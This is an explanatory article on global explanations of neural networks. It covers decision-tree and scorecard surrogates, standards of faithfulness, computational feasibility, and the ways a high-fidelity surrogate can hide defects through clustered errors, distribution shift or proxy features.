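# Global explanations of neural networks: can any be both faithful and computationally feasible?

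## What is a global explanation, and when is it correct?

A global explanation of a neural network describes how the network behaves on every input in a stated set, called the domain. A local explanation describes why the network gave a particular output for one input. When a bank's customer asks why a network turned down her loan, a local explanation may be enough. A regulator who asks whether the same network ever turns people down because of their age needs a description that holds for all applicants, including people who have not applied yet.

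People want global explanations because they cannot read the network itself. An inspector studies the explanation instead and uses it to decide whether to approve the network. Where the explanation does not match the network, the inspector can miss a defect, meaning behaviour that the network's users would reject if they knew of it. So the explanation has to match the network and be feasible to compute. Both requirements must be defined precisely before anyone can judge whether a method meets them.

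Mathematically, a neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers (the pixels of an image, the fields of a form) and returns one or more numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that, oddly, researchers still do not understand the system even though they have the complete formula, can compute the output for any input and can repeat every experiment perfectly.

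The formula consists of many units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a non-linear function to the result. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. In a ReLU network, a linear region is a part of the input space where the same units give positive outputs, so the whole network reduces to one fixed linear formula there.

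### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂ = |x₁ − x₂|

The network classifies an input as positive when y is above 0.5 and negative otherwise. At most one hidden unit is on at a time, so there are two linear regions, one on each side of the diagonal x₁ = x₂. The domain is the unit square, and the positive inputs fill two triangles in opposite corners that together cover a quarter of the square.

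The function comes from *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023), which uses it as a continuous version of XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. No linear formula can reproduce XOR, so it is about the smallest problem that needs a neural network.

### The forms a global explanation takes

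A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, trained to imitate the network's outputs and read in its place. An exact rewriting turns the network's formula into an equivalent but more readable one; for the small network it is "if x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = x₁ − x₂, otherwise y = x₂ − x₁". A feature set lists the inputs that determine the output whatever values the other inputs take. A circuit is a part of the network's internal graph that produces the behaviour being explained on its own.

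Feature sets show the step from local to global most exactly. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, write (x_S; z_rest) for an input that takes its values from x on the features in S and from z everywhere else. The set S is a local sufficient reason for the output at x if

f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every z,

and a global sufficient reason if the same equation holds for every x and every z. In the small network, consider the input (0.5, 0.9). With x₁ at exactly 0.5 the difference can never exceed 0.5, so x₁ alone guarantees the negative class, and {x₁} is a local sufficient reason. Move x₁ to 0.6 and the guarantee is gone, because x₂ = 0 would give a positive. The only global sufficient reason contains both inputs.

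*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) makes the same distinction for circuits. A local circuit reproduces the network's output on a finite set of known inputs, while a global circuit does so on all possible inputs. The unit h₁ alone reproduces y wherever x₁ is at least as large as x₂, and returns zero on the other half of the square.

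The domain of an explanation can be a single input, all inputs, or anything in between. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) vary the extent of this domain, which they call coverage, by fitting surrogates inside spheres of growing radius around an input. They find that accuracy tends to fall as the radius grows, so an explanation is hard to judge if its domain isn't stated.

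Whether a global explanation is correct can depend on the domain of inputs it covers. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, gives an example using a decision tree, not a neural network, that classifies images of digits from sixteen blocks with four possible values each. On 510 distinct held-out images, eleven blocks were enough to recover every prediction. Over all 4¹⁶ combinations of values, about 4.3 billion, the smallest sufficient set has fifteen. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives a pair of inputs showing that it can't be removed; one pair differs only in the top-left block and receives two different predictions. Many of those combinations may not look like any digit a person would write, but if the system accepts them as input, the eleven-block explanation is wrong about the system.

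### Four standards of correctness

Let E be the explanation, f the network and D the domain. "Correct" can mean any of four things, which differ in strength and usually in how much computation they require.

**Agreement on a sample.** Someone collects inputs x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ⁿ⁾, runs both the network and the explanation on them, and counts matches:

fidelity(E) = (number of i with E(x⁽ⁱ⁾) = f(x⁽ⁱ⁾)) / n

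Most work on surrogates reports fidelity, while research on circuits often reports one minus fidelity and calls it circuit error. Fidelity is easy to compute, but a poor explanation can score well on it. Suppose the explanation of the small network is "positive when exactly one input is above 0.5". Its fidelity is 100% on the four corners of the square, the only points where XOR is defined, but 75% over the whole square. At (0.6, 0.4), for example, the rule gives positive, while the network computes 0.2 and gives negative. The cruder explanation "always negative" also reaches 75% over the whole square, although it misses every positive input. Poyiadzi and colleagues guard against this by reporting agreement separately for positives and negatives.

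**Agreement with a stated probability.** Here the claim concerns a distribution P over the domain and not just the inputs somebody happened to try:

Pr[E(x) = f(x)] ≥ ρ, for x drawn from P

Since the evidence is still a random sample, the claim also needs a confidence level, 1 − δ. For example, *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024), which studies surrogates around a single input, requires at least 99% of a region's volume to be faithful with at least 99% confidence. Checking an explanation that is already fixed takes few samples. If true agreement were below 99%, the chance of seeing no mismatch in n independent draws would be below 0.99ⁿ, and 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. So 459 draws without a mismatch are enough for a network of any size, provided that the draws come from P and were not used to build the explanation. The guarantee does not identify where the remaining 1% lies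 or what the network does there. It also no longer holds if the inputs in use follow a different distribution.

**Bounded error on the whole domain.** For numerical outputs one can require that the explanation never be far off:

|E(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in D

Schlüter and colleagues call two networks that meet this condition ε-similar. A related approach replaces the single approximation with a lower and an upper bound that hold over the full input domain. Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro (2022), in *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction*, construct such bounds and make them exact at one chosen input. The weakness of this approach is that correct bounds can be too loose to be informative. For example, the small network's output does lie between 0 and 1, but a reader learns almost nothing from that.

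An explanation with a small ε can also disagree with the network's classification near a decision threshold. For example, rounding both inputs to one decimal before subtracting gives a result that is never more than 0.1 away from y. But at (0.84, 0.26), the network computes 0.58, which is classified as positive, while the rounded version computes 0.5, which is classified as negative.

**Exact equality.** Nothing is left over:

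E(x) = f(x) for every x in D

Equality is stricter than agreement with probability 1. The XOR classifier of Schlüter and colleagues uses the threshold "0.5 or more", while the network above uses "more than 0.5". The two classifiers differ only on two line segments, which have no area, so they agree with probability 1 under a uniform distribution but are not equal. Few users would care about those segments, but in a network with thousands of inputs, a set of negligible probability can contain the inputs an attacker is looking for.

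An explanation is faithful in the strict sense only if it matches the network exactly, or within a bounded error, over the whole stated domain. In both cases, the error and the domain are part of the claim. The literature uses the term more loosely. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats faithfulness as a matter of degree and leaves the choice of metric to the application, but it grants that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation on some domains of inputs.

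All four standards compare the explanation with the network rather than with the world. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a linear surrogate that closely matched a network for predicting medical insurance costs but predicted the actual costs less well. Someone looking for defects should compare the explanation with the network, because a description that corrected the network's mistakes would hide them.

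### Right outputs and the right mechanism

An explanation can have every output right and still be wrong about how the network arrives at them. Consider a second network with three hidden units:

g₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), g₂ = ReLU(x₁), g₃ = ReLU(x₂), y = 2g₁ − g₂ + g₃

On the unit square, this also equals |x₁ − x₂| at every point. It therefore meets the standard of exact equality as an account of the first network's outputs there, but it is false as an account of how that network computes them. Outside the square, the two networks can give different outputs. At (−1, 0), the first returns 1 and the second returns 0.

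Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the match in outputs behavioural faithfulness. They define explanatory faithfulness as how closely the explanation's intermediate values match the network's activations, layer by layer, over some distribution of data. Defining a match for the mechanism therefore involves the same choice between a sample, a probability, a bound and exact equality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a circuit that accounts for average behaviour may miss a pathway that is active only on unusual or adversarial prompts.

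Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how far correct outputs narrow down the mechanism. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, listed every possible circuit in it, and ran each circuit alone on the validation data. Eighty-five circuits reproduced the behaviour without error. On average, the units in each of these circuits could be read as logic gates in about 536 different ways, giving about 45,500 readings in total. The team then took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where interventions would have the effect that the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 placements in total.

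The problem worsened in larger networks, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. The number fell when the team trained one network on several logic gates at once, so training a network on more tasks may leave fewer possible readings. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks, but the problem also occurs beyond them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two published analyses of the same model that both looked valid but proposed mutually inconsistent mechanisms.

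Being right about the mechanism is a stronger property than being right about the outputs. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) require that a reader be able to reconstruct each component from its explanation to within a tolerance ε, and observe that a reader who can do this can also reconstruct the whole network. (With a tolerance above zero the errors may add up: if h₁ and h₂ are each off by at most ε, y may be off by 2ε.) But an explanation can give the right outputs and still be wrong about the components, as the three-unit network shows. Correct outputs over the whole of a stated domain are enough for finding defects within it, because a defect is a fault in behaviour. The mechanism matters to people who want to change the network or predict what it will do on inputs outside the domain.

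### What counts as feasible

Feasibility concerns how the time and memory a method needs, and the size of the explanation it produces, grow with the size of the network. Bassan and colleagues even call a model interpretable when someone can compute explanations of it efficiently. Explanation size has to count because perfect faithfulness is trivial to achieve without a limit on it. The entire network is a sufficient circuit of itself, as Adolfi and colleagues note. The complete list of inputs is likewise always a sufficient feature set, but neither explanation helps a reader.

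The work grows polynomially if it stays below some fixed power of the network's size n, and exponentially if each added unit or input multiplies it by a constant factor. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which is too many steps for any computer.

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by this kind of growth. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP contains those in which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, though finding the proof may take far longer. For example, "Does any input push this network's output above 0.9?" is in NP because any such input proves the "yes". coNP contains the problems in which a "no" has such a proof. "Does this explanation agree with the network on every input?" is in coNP because a single input where they disagree proves the "no". The second level of the polynomial hierarchy,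 written Σ₂ᵖ, combines the two patterns, as in "Is there a set of at most ten features that fixes the output for this applicant, whatever the other features are?" Checking a proposed set still requires showing that the output stays the same for all values of the other features. A problem is complete for a class when it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for the whole class. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as everything in NP, whether or not the problem itself is in NP. Nobody has proved that NP contains more than P, but most researchers believe it. If they are right, no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem in polynomial time, though particular networks may still be easy.

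## How are global surrogates made, and how closely do they match the network?

Surrogates are the oldest kind of global explanation and take the least computation. A program runs the network on many inputs, records the outputs, and fits a simpler model to the recorded pairs. Most such programs use only the network's inputs and outputs, so they work on any architecture. Surrogates are fitted only to agree with the network on a sample, the weakest of the four standards, so they can avoid the hard search problems described above.

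### Growing a tree from the network's outputs

A decision tree sends an input down a series of splits. Each split checks a condition such as "x₁ is above 0.5", and each leaf at the bottom holds a class. The simplest way to imitate a network with a tree is to replace the true labels in the network's training data with the network's outputs, then run an ordinary tree-learning program. But every split divides the data, so the program chooses the lower splits using only a few examples.

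Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, noticed that this shortage is avoidable, because a network can label any input, including an invented one. Their algorithm, TREPAN, works as follows:

1. Run the network on the training examples and use its outputs as labels.
2. Estimate from the training data how the values of each feature are distributed.
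3. Choose the leaf where a new split could raise fidelity most. TREPAN scores each leaf by the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those inputs on which tree and network disagree.
4. Generate random inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf, label them with the network, and continue until there are at least 1,000 examples. Then choose the split that best separates the classes.
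5. Generate more inputs for each new leaf. If nearly all of them belong to one class, close the leaf.
6. Return to step 3, and stop when no open leaf remains or the tree has 15 splits.

A TREPAN split can also combine conditions, as in "at least two of these three hold".

In step 2, TREPAN treats the features as independent, so it may generate combinations of feature values that never occur together. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training data, which can preserve some of the relations between features. They also prove that, as the number of samples per leaf grows, their tree converges to the one the same procedure would build with unlimited data. This removes sampling error, but the limiting tree still has a fixed size and is built greedily, one split at a time. The theorem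 does not bound how far that tree is from the network.

With a finite sample, the extracted tree depends partly on chance. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and compared them in pairs. With 2,000 samples, 52% of corresponding nodes were identical, and with 20,000 samples, 67% were. Two people inspecting the same model could therefore get noticeably different explanations.

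*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out an alternative to greedy growth: solvers that find optimal trees can fit surrogates if the model's outputs replace the true labels. The result would be the best tree of its size for the sample, with no guarantee of how closely it matches the model on other inputs.

### Measured fidelity

Craven and Shavlik extracted trees from networks with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. They measured fidelity on examples held back from training.

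| Task | Features | Splits in the tree (average) | Fidelity | Tree's accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional voting | 15 | 11.2 | 95.9% | 90.8% |
| Heart disease | 13 | 11.8 | 94.1% | 81.8% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 10.0 | 92.4% | 91.4% |
| DNA promoters | 57 | 9.2 | 85.7% | 87.6% |

The heart-disease data cover 303 patients, so 94.1% agreement means the tree and the network disagreed on about 18 of them. On the promoter task, the tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network.

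Bastani and colleagues report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both false negatives and false positives. Their trees scored 0.997 against neural networks on a dermatology dataset, 0.956 on breast cancer and 0.842 on prostate cancer, which has data on only 97 patients. A workshop version, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), reports 0.913 for a 31-node tree imitating a neural network that identifies the origin of wines.

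Even surrogates at this level can expose real defects, especially those that drive most of a model's predictions. Bastani and colleagues trained random forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately included the time to recurrence as an input, which reveals the outcome. They then extracted ten trees of only seven nodes each. The invalid feature appeared in all ten trees and at the top of six.

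Fidelity gives every disagreement the same weight, whatever its consequences. The workshop paper also extracts a tree from a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart and earns a reward of 200. The extracted tree matched the controller's choices on 86.8% of test states and earned 190.0 when used in its place. A tree from a standard learning program matched 83.8% but earned only 35.6.

### How fidelity falls as the surrogate shrinks

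The small network from the previous section shows the effect of size exactly. The rule "positive when exactly one input is above 0.5" is a tree with three splits, one on x₁, then one on x₂ in each branch. It is positive on two quarter-squares, or 1/2 of the square. The network is positive on 1/4 of the square, all of it inside the rule's positive area, because two inputs that differ by more than 0.5 must fall on opposite sides of 0.5. The rule and the network therefore disagree on 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 of the square, so the rule's fidelity over the whole square is 75%.

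Better thresholds help. If the tree still splits x₁ at 0.5 but requires x₂ to be below 0.25 on one side and above 0.75 on the other, the same three splits reach 87.5%. The best possible results for inputs spread evenly over the square are these:

| Splits in the tree | Best possible fidelity |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 83.3% |
| 3 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 91.7% |

The four-split tree outputs positive when one input is above 2/3 and the other is below 1/3. A greedy program would not find this tree, because the best first split on its own is at about 0.19 or 0.81. No finite tree with boundaries parallel to the axes can reach 100% agreement with the network, because the network's boundaries are diagonal. A tree that could split on the difference x₁ − x₂ would match the network exactly with only two splits.

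The trade-off between size and fidelity depends on which conditions a split may use. Richer conditions shorten the tree but make each split harder to read. TREPAN's trees for protein-coding DNA averaged 10 splits, but those splits contained 36 separate conditions.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, measured the same trade-off on much larger networks, using language models with 0.8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to sort texts into two classes. Their surrogate is a scorecard that adds up weights for a few yes-or-no variables and gives one class if the total is above zero and the other if it isn't. Averaged over six tasks, scorecards matched 76.7% of the network's decisions on held-out texts with one variable, 81.1% with two and 88.8% with sixteen. Always giving the network's more common answer would match between 50.0% and 57.2%, depending on the task.

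Fidelity varied widely around the average. With sixteen variables, it was 98.3% for detecting spam in text messages and 75.0% for detecting sarcasm. It was also lower when the networks were wrong, with the scorecards reproducing 66.2% of the decisions on 281 misclassified texts.

Gao and colleagues get these variables by translating the network's internal activations into words from its vocabulary. A variable is "on" when its word ranks among the strongest at some position in the text. In a review calling a film "soooo bad", the word "soooo" turned on the variable *amazing*. Across the six tasks, when a variable was on, its word appeared in the text only 9.8% of the time, so a reader who takes the names literally will misread the scorecard. Gao and colleagues trained a separate network with 33 million parameters to predict the scorecard's variables from the text. Together, this network and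 the scorecard matched 91.1% of the original decisions, but this adds a second neural network that nobody can read.

### A few local models in place of one tree

A single simple formula can fail even when the network is simple in every part. The least-squares linear approximation to the small network's output y over the whole square is the constant 1/3, which describes neither of the network's two linear regions. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-Adaptive Inference* that a statistical model fitted to several groups can fail in the same way, by describing an average case that does not exist.

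*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) therefore builds a global explanation out of local ones. It first fits several hundred simple models, each around a different input. It then calculates the error of every model on every input in the data. Finally, it picks models one at a time, always adding the one that most improves the collection, until it has the number the user asked for. For the small network, nearly all the local models would be x₁ − x₂ or x₂ − x₁, and one of each would be enough.

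One version of the procedure maximises the share of inputs that at least one chosen model predicts within a set tolerance. Greedy selection then reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the share that the best collection of the same size could reach. This guarantee covers only the selection from the available local models on the available data, so if none of those models fits the network well, the selection won't either.

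Seppäläinen and colleagues tested ExplainReduce on twelve datasets, four of them with neural networks, which predicted incomes, life expectancy, properties of molecules and the source of telescope signals. On most datasets, about five models had as low an error on unseen inputs as the full set of 500, and adding more made little difference. (They call this error "fidelity", so in their results lower is better, and the numbers are not comparable with TREPAN's percentages.)

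That comparison is against the set of 500 local models, which may itself match the network poorly. On the income data, a single linear model had a lower error on unseen inputs than the set of local models did, although it stayed within the tolerance on only about 60% of the data.

For a new input, ExplainReduce finds the most similar training example and uses the model assigned to it. In the small network, a new input just across the diagonal from its nearest training example would get the wrong formula. At (0.50, 0.48), the explanation would then return −0.02 where the network returns 0.02. The error is small here because the two formulas agree at the diagonal. But a reader applying the explanation by hand needs the training data as well as the five formulas, so the training data counts toward the explanation's size.

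### What a sample can establish

The calculation behind the 459 draws in the previous section also gives an approximate general rule. If a surrogate and its network agree on all of n random inputs, their rate of disagreement p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms, since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that observing no cases does not show that a drug never causes the effect.

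With 3,000 draws and no disagreements, the bound is 0.1%, and with 3 million it is one in a million. The digit classifier in the previous section accepts about 4.3 billion different inputs, so even a rate of one in a million could still leave about 4,300 disagreements. Ruling them all out would require checking every input or proving that the surrogate always matches the network.

TREPAN uses similar reasoning to decide when to close a leaf. It requires 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs reaching the leaf share a class, which by the 3/n rule takes about 60 queries without an exception. Up to one input in twenty at a closed leaf may therefore belong to a different class.

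Like any guarantee from random draws, the bound holds only for the distribution that the inputs came from. For the tree with 75% fidelity, eleven random points from the unit square have about a 96% chance of revealing a disagreement with the network. But if both inputs are always below 0.5, the tree and the network both give negatives, so no number of draws will reveal a disagreement. If x₁ is always between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, the tree always gives a positive and the network always gives a negative, so fidelity is zero.

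### What it costs

Running the network takes most of the computation. TREPAN's limits of 15 splits and at least 1,000 examples per split imply roughly 15,000 runs on a small dataset, plus the queries for closing leaves. Bastani and colleagues drew 1,000 samples at a time for a model with 384 input features, and 200 for the controller, which has four. The time for one run grows about in proportion to the number of weights, so extracting a tree of the same size from a network a thousand times larger takes about a thousand times as long. That is still feasible for anyone with enough computing power to use the network. Testing the finished surrogate is just as feasible, because the n in 3/n does not depend on the network's size.

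The slow step in ExplainReduce is making the local models. With an explainer that samples around each input, making 500 local models with 1,000 samples each would take half a million runs of the network. On the income data, selecting a few local models took seconds, while two competing methods took hundreds or thousands of seconds.

Finding the smallest surrogate that reaches a given fidelity is much harder. Gao and colleagues prove that finding the fewest variables for their scorecards is NP-hard, so their program ranks the candidate variables and takes the top ones. This shortcut seems to lose little fidelity, at least for very small scorecards. When they tried every pair of variables, the best pairs matched 82.1% of the network's decisions, compared with 81.1% for the top-ranked pairs.

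For larger networks, the inputs are a bigger obstacle than the size. Splits on single features make sense for a loan application with twenty fields, but a split on one pixel of a photograph tells a reader almost nothing. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by taking their variables from inside the network. With sixteen variables, they reached between 77.3% and 95.3% fidelity on models of up to 4 billion parameters. However, those models only chose between two classes. A chatbot produces open-ended text, and the leaves of a tree can't list all its possible answers.

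## How can an explanation that usually agrees with the network hide a defect?

Fidelity is an average, so it does not show where the disagreements are. Suppose a bank's network decides 1,000,000 loan applications and a surrogate predicts 99.9% of the decisions correctly. The 1,000 wrong predictions might be scattered among all the applicants, or they might all concern one group of 2,000 people, in which case fidelity within that group is 50%. If the network refuses everyone in the group, the surrogate predicts approval for half of them, and an inspector who reads only the surrogate will think the group's approval rate is 50% when it is zero.

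### Disagreements can cluster in one group

If overall fidelity is F and a group makes up a share w of all inputs, the surrogate can disagree with the network on up to (1 − F)/w of the group, capped at 100%. For the bank, this limit is 0.1%/0.2%, or 50%. If the group were half as large, at 0.1% of inputs, the surrogate could disagree with the network on every member.

Randomly sampling all applicants is a slow way to find such a cluster. It takes about 3,500 applicants to have about a 97% chance of revealing a disagreement, compared with five if they are drawn from the affected group. But somebody has to suspect that group before they can sample from it.

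The way programs build surrogates makes these clusters more likely. TREPAN, for example, chooses which leaf to split next by multiplying each leaf's share of the inputs by its rate of disagreement with the network, which favours leaves with many inputs. A leaf that held exactly the 2,000 people would score 0.2% × 50% = 0.1%. A leaf with 10% of the inputs and 5% disagreement would score 0.5%, so TREPAN would split that one first. With a limit of 15 splits, it might stop before splitting the smaller leaf.

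Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how much fidelity differs between groups. They trained neural networks on four datasets and imitated each network with a small decision tree and with an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. None of the models received the person's group as an input. The table shows how far, in percentage points, fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average.

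| What the network predicts | Groups compared | Additive model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 2 (sex) | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | 5 (race) | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | 2 (sex) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | 2 (race) | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Only the bar exam data produced a large gap. Its test set had about 2,000 people in five groups, so the figure for the worst group may come from fairly few people, although the gap persisted over five repetitions. Balagopalan and colleagues also gave the tree-learning program equal numbers of examples from each group, but this did not reliably narrow the gaps.

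Later work suggests why. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated data to vary one possible cause at a time. They used LIME, which fits a linear surrogate around a single input, so their results concern local explanations. Making one group scarce in the training data produced a fidelity gap of at most 1.6 points. Removing part of that group's range of feature values produced a gap of about 4.5 points. When the same feature predicted the outcome differently in the two groups, the gap reached 27.6 points. More examples from a group therefore help little if a different rule applies to that group and the surrogate is too simple to include it. On real income data with equal numbers of men and women, the gap for neural networks was 6.7 to 7.8 points.

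These comparisons depend on groups that the datasets already label. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) extends the comparisons to text, using pairs of sentences that differ only in words such as "she" and "he". But a cluster can be made up of people who share an unusual combination of features that nobody has named. Balagopalan and colleagues didn't even examine combinations of protected groups, because the samples would have been too small.

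### The inputs can change

A surrogate can also match the network almost perfectly on familiar inputs and then fail when the inputs change. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this on small transformers, the type of network used in language models. They trained the transformers on sequences of brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket still open. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The networks picked the right closing bracket every time on familiar patterns, almost every time on new ones, and about 75% of the time on sequences with deeper nesting.

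Friedman and colleagues then made simplified copies of the networks. An attention layer in a transformer compares vectors to determine which earlier positions should influence a prediction. One kind of copy kept only the few directions in which these vectors varied most over 1,000 training sequences. With just four directions, the copy matched nearly 100% of the network's predictions on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the network still predicted correctly, but the copy often differed from it. The simplified vectors seem to preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but to lose finer distinctions that the network needs for unfamiliar sequences.

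Another copy put all the attention on the single highest-scoring position. It matched the network well on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the network. That kind of mismatch is worse for an inspector, who would miss some of the network's failures by studying only the copy.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in somewhat larger networks that they trained to predict the next character in Java code. Simplified copies matched these networks less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, and the gap was largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. For one attention component, agreement on such names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. But agreement did not visibly drop on more deeply nested Java code. The networks were small and the team simplified one component at a time, so the experiments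 don't establish how large the effect is in current language models.

Simplification can hide a defect because it keeps whatever varies most and can drop something important that varies less. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping two directions of its internal activity preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance unless at least four were kept.

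The same thing can happen to surrogates that use only inputs and outputs. *Faithful to What?* describes a network that predicts California house prices and a linear surrogate for it, with training limited to the middle 80% of incomes. It measures fidelity with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always predicting the network's average output. R² was about 0.65 in the middle range and 0.29 in the poorest tenth.

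Two studies from 2026 find related problems in explanations of larger language models. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. They varied the wording, complexity or subject of a task and checked whether a circuit from one version still accounted for the model's behaviour on another. Circuits carried over in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. A circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. A score of 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the model's preference for the right answer.

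Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied explanations that rebuild a network's internal activations from a learned dictionary of directions. When the inputs change, the activations may lie along other directions. Suppose, in two dimensions, that familiar inputs produce activations along a horizontal line, and the dictionary contains only that line. If new inputs produce activations along a line tilted by an angle θ, the dictionary misses a share sin²θ of their squared length, which is 25% at 30 degrees and 100% at 90 degrees. Lim and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on this loss for any number of dimensions.

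They also offer a repair that rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and then refits it. In their tests, it did at least as well as retraining the dictionary on the new inputs. But it needs activations from those inputs, so nobody can apply it ahead of an unexpected change.

### Two features can stand in for each other

Suppose a network refuses every applicant under 25, and a surrogate refuses everyone with a credit history shorter than seven years. If all the applicants in the data opened their first account on their eighteenth birthday, the two rules always agree and fidelity is 100%. A regulator who reads the surrogate will find an ordinary rule about credit history and no sign that the network uses age.

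The network approves a 40-year-old who moved to the country two years ago, but the surrogate refuses them. If the domain includes such people, the surrogate is not faithful. If it includes only people who opened an account at 18, the surrogate matches the network on every output, but those outputs can't show whether the network relies on age or credit history. To find out, someone has to run the network on applicants outside the domain whose credit history doesn't follow from their age, and may have to invent them.

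TREPAN's unrealistic inputs are an advantage here because they include 40-year-olds with short credit histories, for whom the two rules give different answers. A program that samples only realistic combinations would never generate such an input if the data contain none.

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) proves that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead people about whether to trust a model, because when features are correlated, the explanation can use different features from the model.

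A similar problem arises when researchers study an open language model in place of one whose internals they cannot access. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes", then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much that preference changed. For the typical pair, one model's preferences accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, compared with 45% for the effects of removing sentences. Two models can therefore give similar answers while depending on different parts of the text.

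Part of this difference arises because good models tend to agree on the right answer. When Chlenski and colleagues looked separately at questions whose true answer was yes and those whose true answer was no, the gap between the two measures narrowed. The gap could even reverse when both models were right.

### The surrogate can show a defect that the network lacks

Balagopalan and colleagues prove a simple relation between a surrogate's errors and how fair it appears. Take the difference between two groups' approval rates as the measure of unfairness. Then

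difference in the surrogate = difference in the network + (mean error in group 1 − mean error in group 2)

An error counts as +1 when the surrogate approves someone whom the network refuses, and −1 in the opposite case.

Suppose the network approves 60 of 100 people in group 1 and 40 of 100 in group 2. If the surrogate wrongly refuses ten people in group 1 and wrongly approves ten in group 2, it approves 50 in each group and hides the 20-point difference. Ten errors in each group can also create a false difference, as when the network approves 50 people in each group but the surrogate approves 60 in group 1 and 40 in group 2. In both cases, fidelity is 90% overall and within each group, so reporting it by group would not expose the problem. An auditor also has to check whether the errors go in different directions in the two groups.

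On the bar exam data, the mean errors of two race groups differed by an average of 3.9 points for the additive model and 4.9 points for the tree. On the other three datasets, the differences were at most 1.9 points.

A surrogate can also give a false impression of how well the network does its task. In the medical insurance example from *Faithful to What?*, the surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against actual costs, the network scored 0.87, a linear model fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored 0.67. Someone who judged the network by testing the surrogate on actual costs would wrongly conclude that the network was worse than the linear model.

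With the house prices, the mistake goes the other way. In the richest tenth, the network's typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93, while the surrogate's was 0.84, so testing the surrogate there would make the network look more accurate than it is. Measuring fidelity would not have revealed this, since R² between surrogate and network was about 0.65 in both the middle range and the richest tenth.

### Leads and evidence of absence

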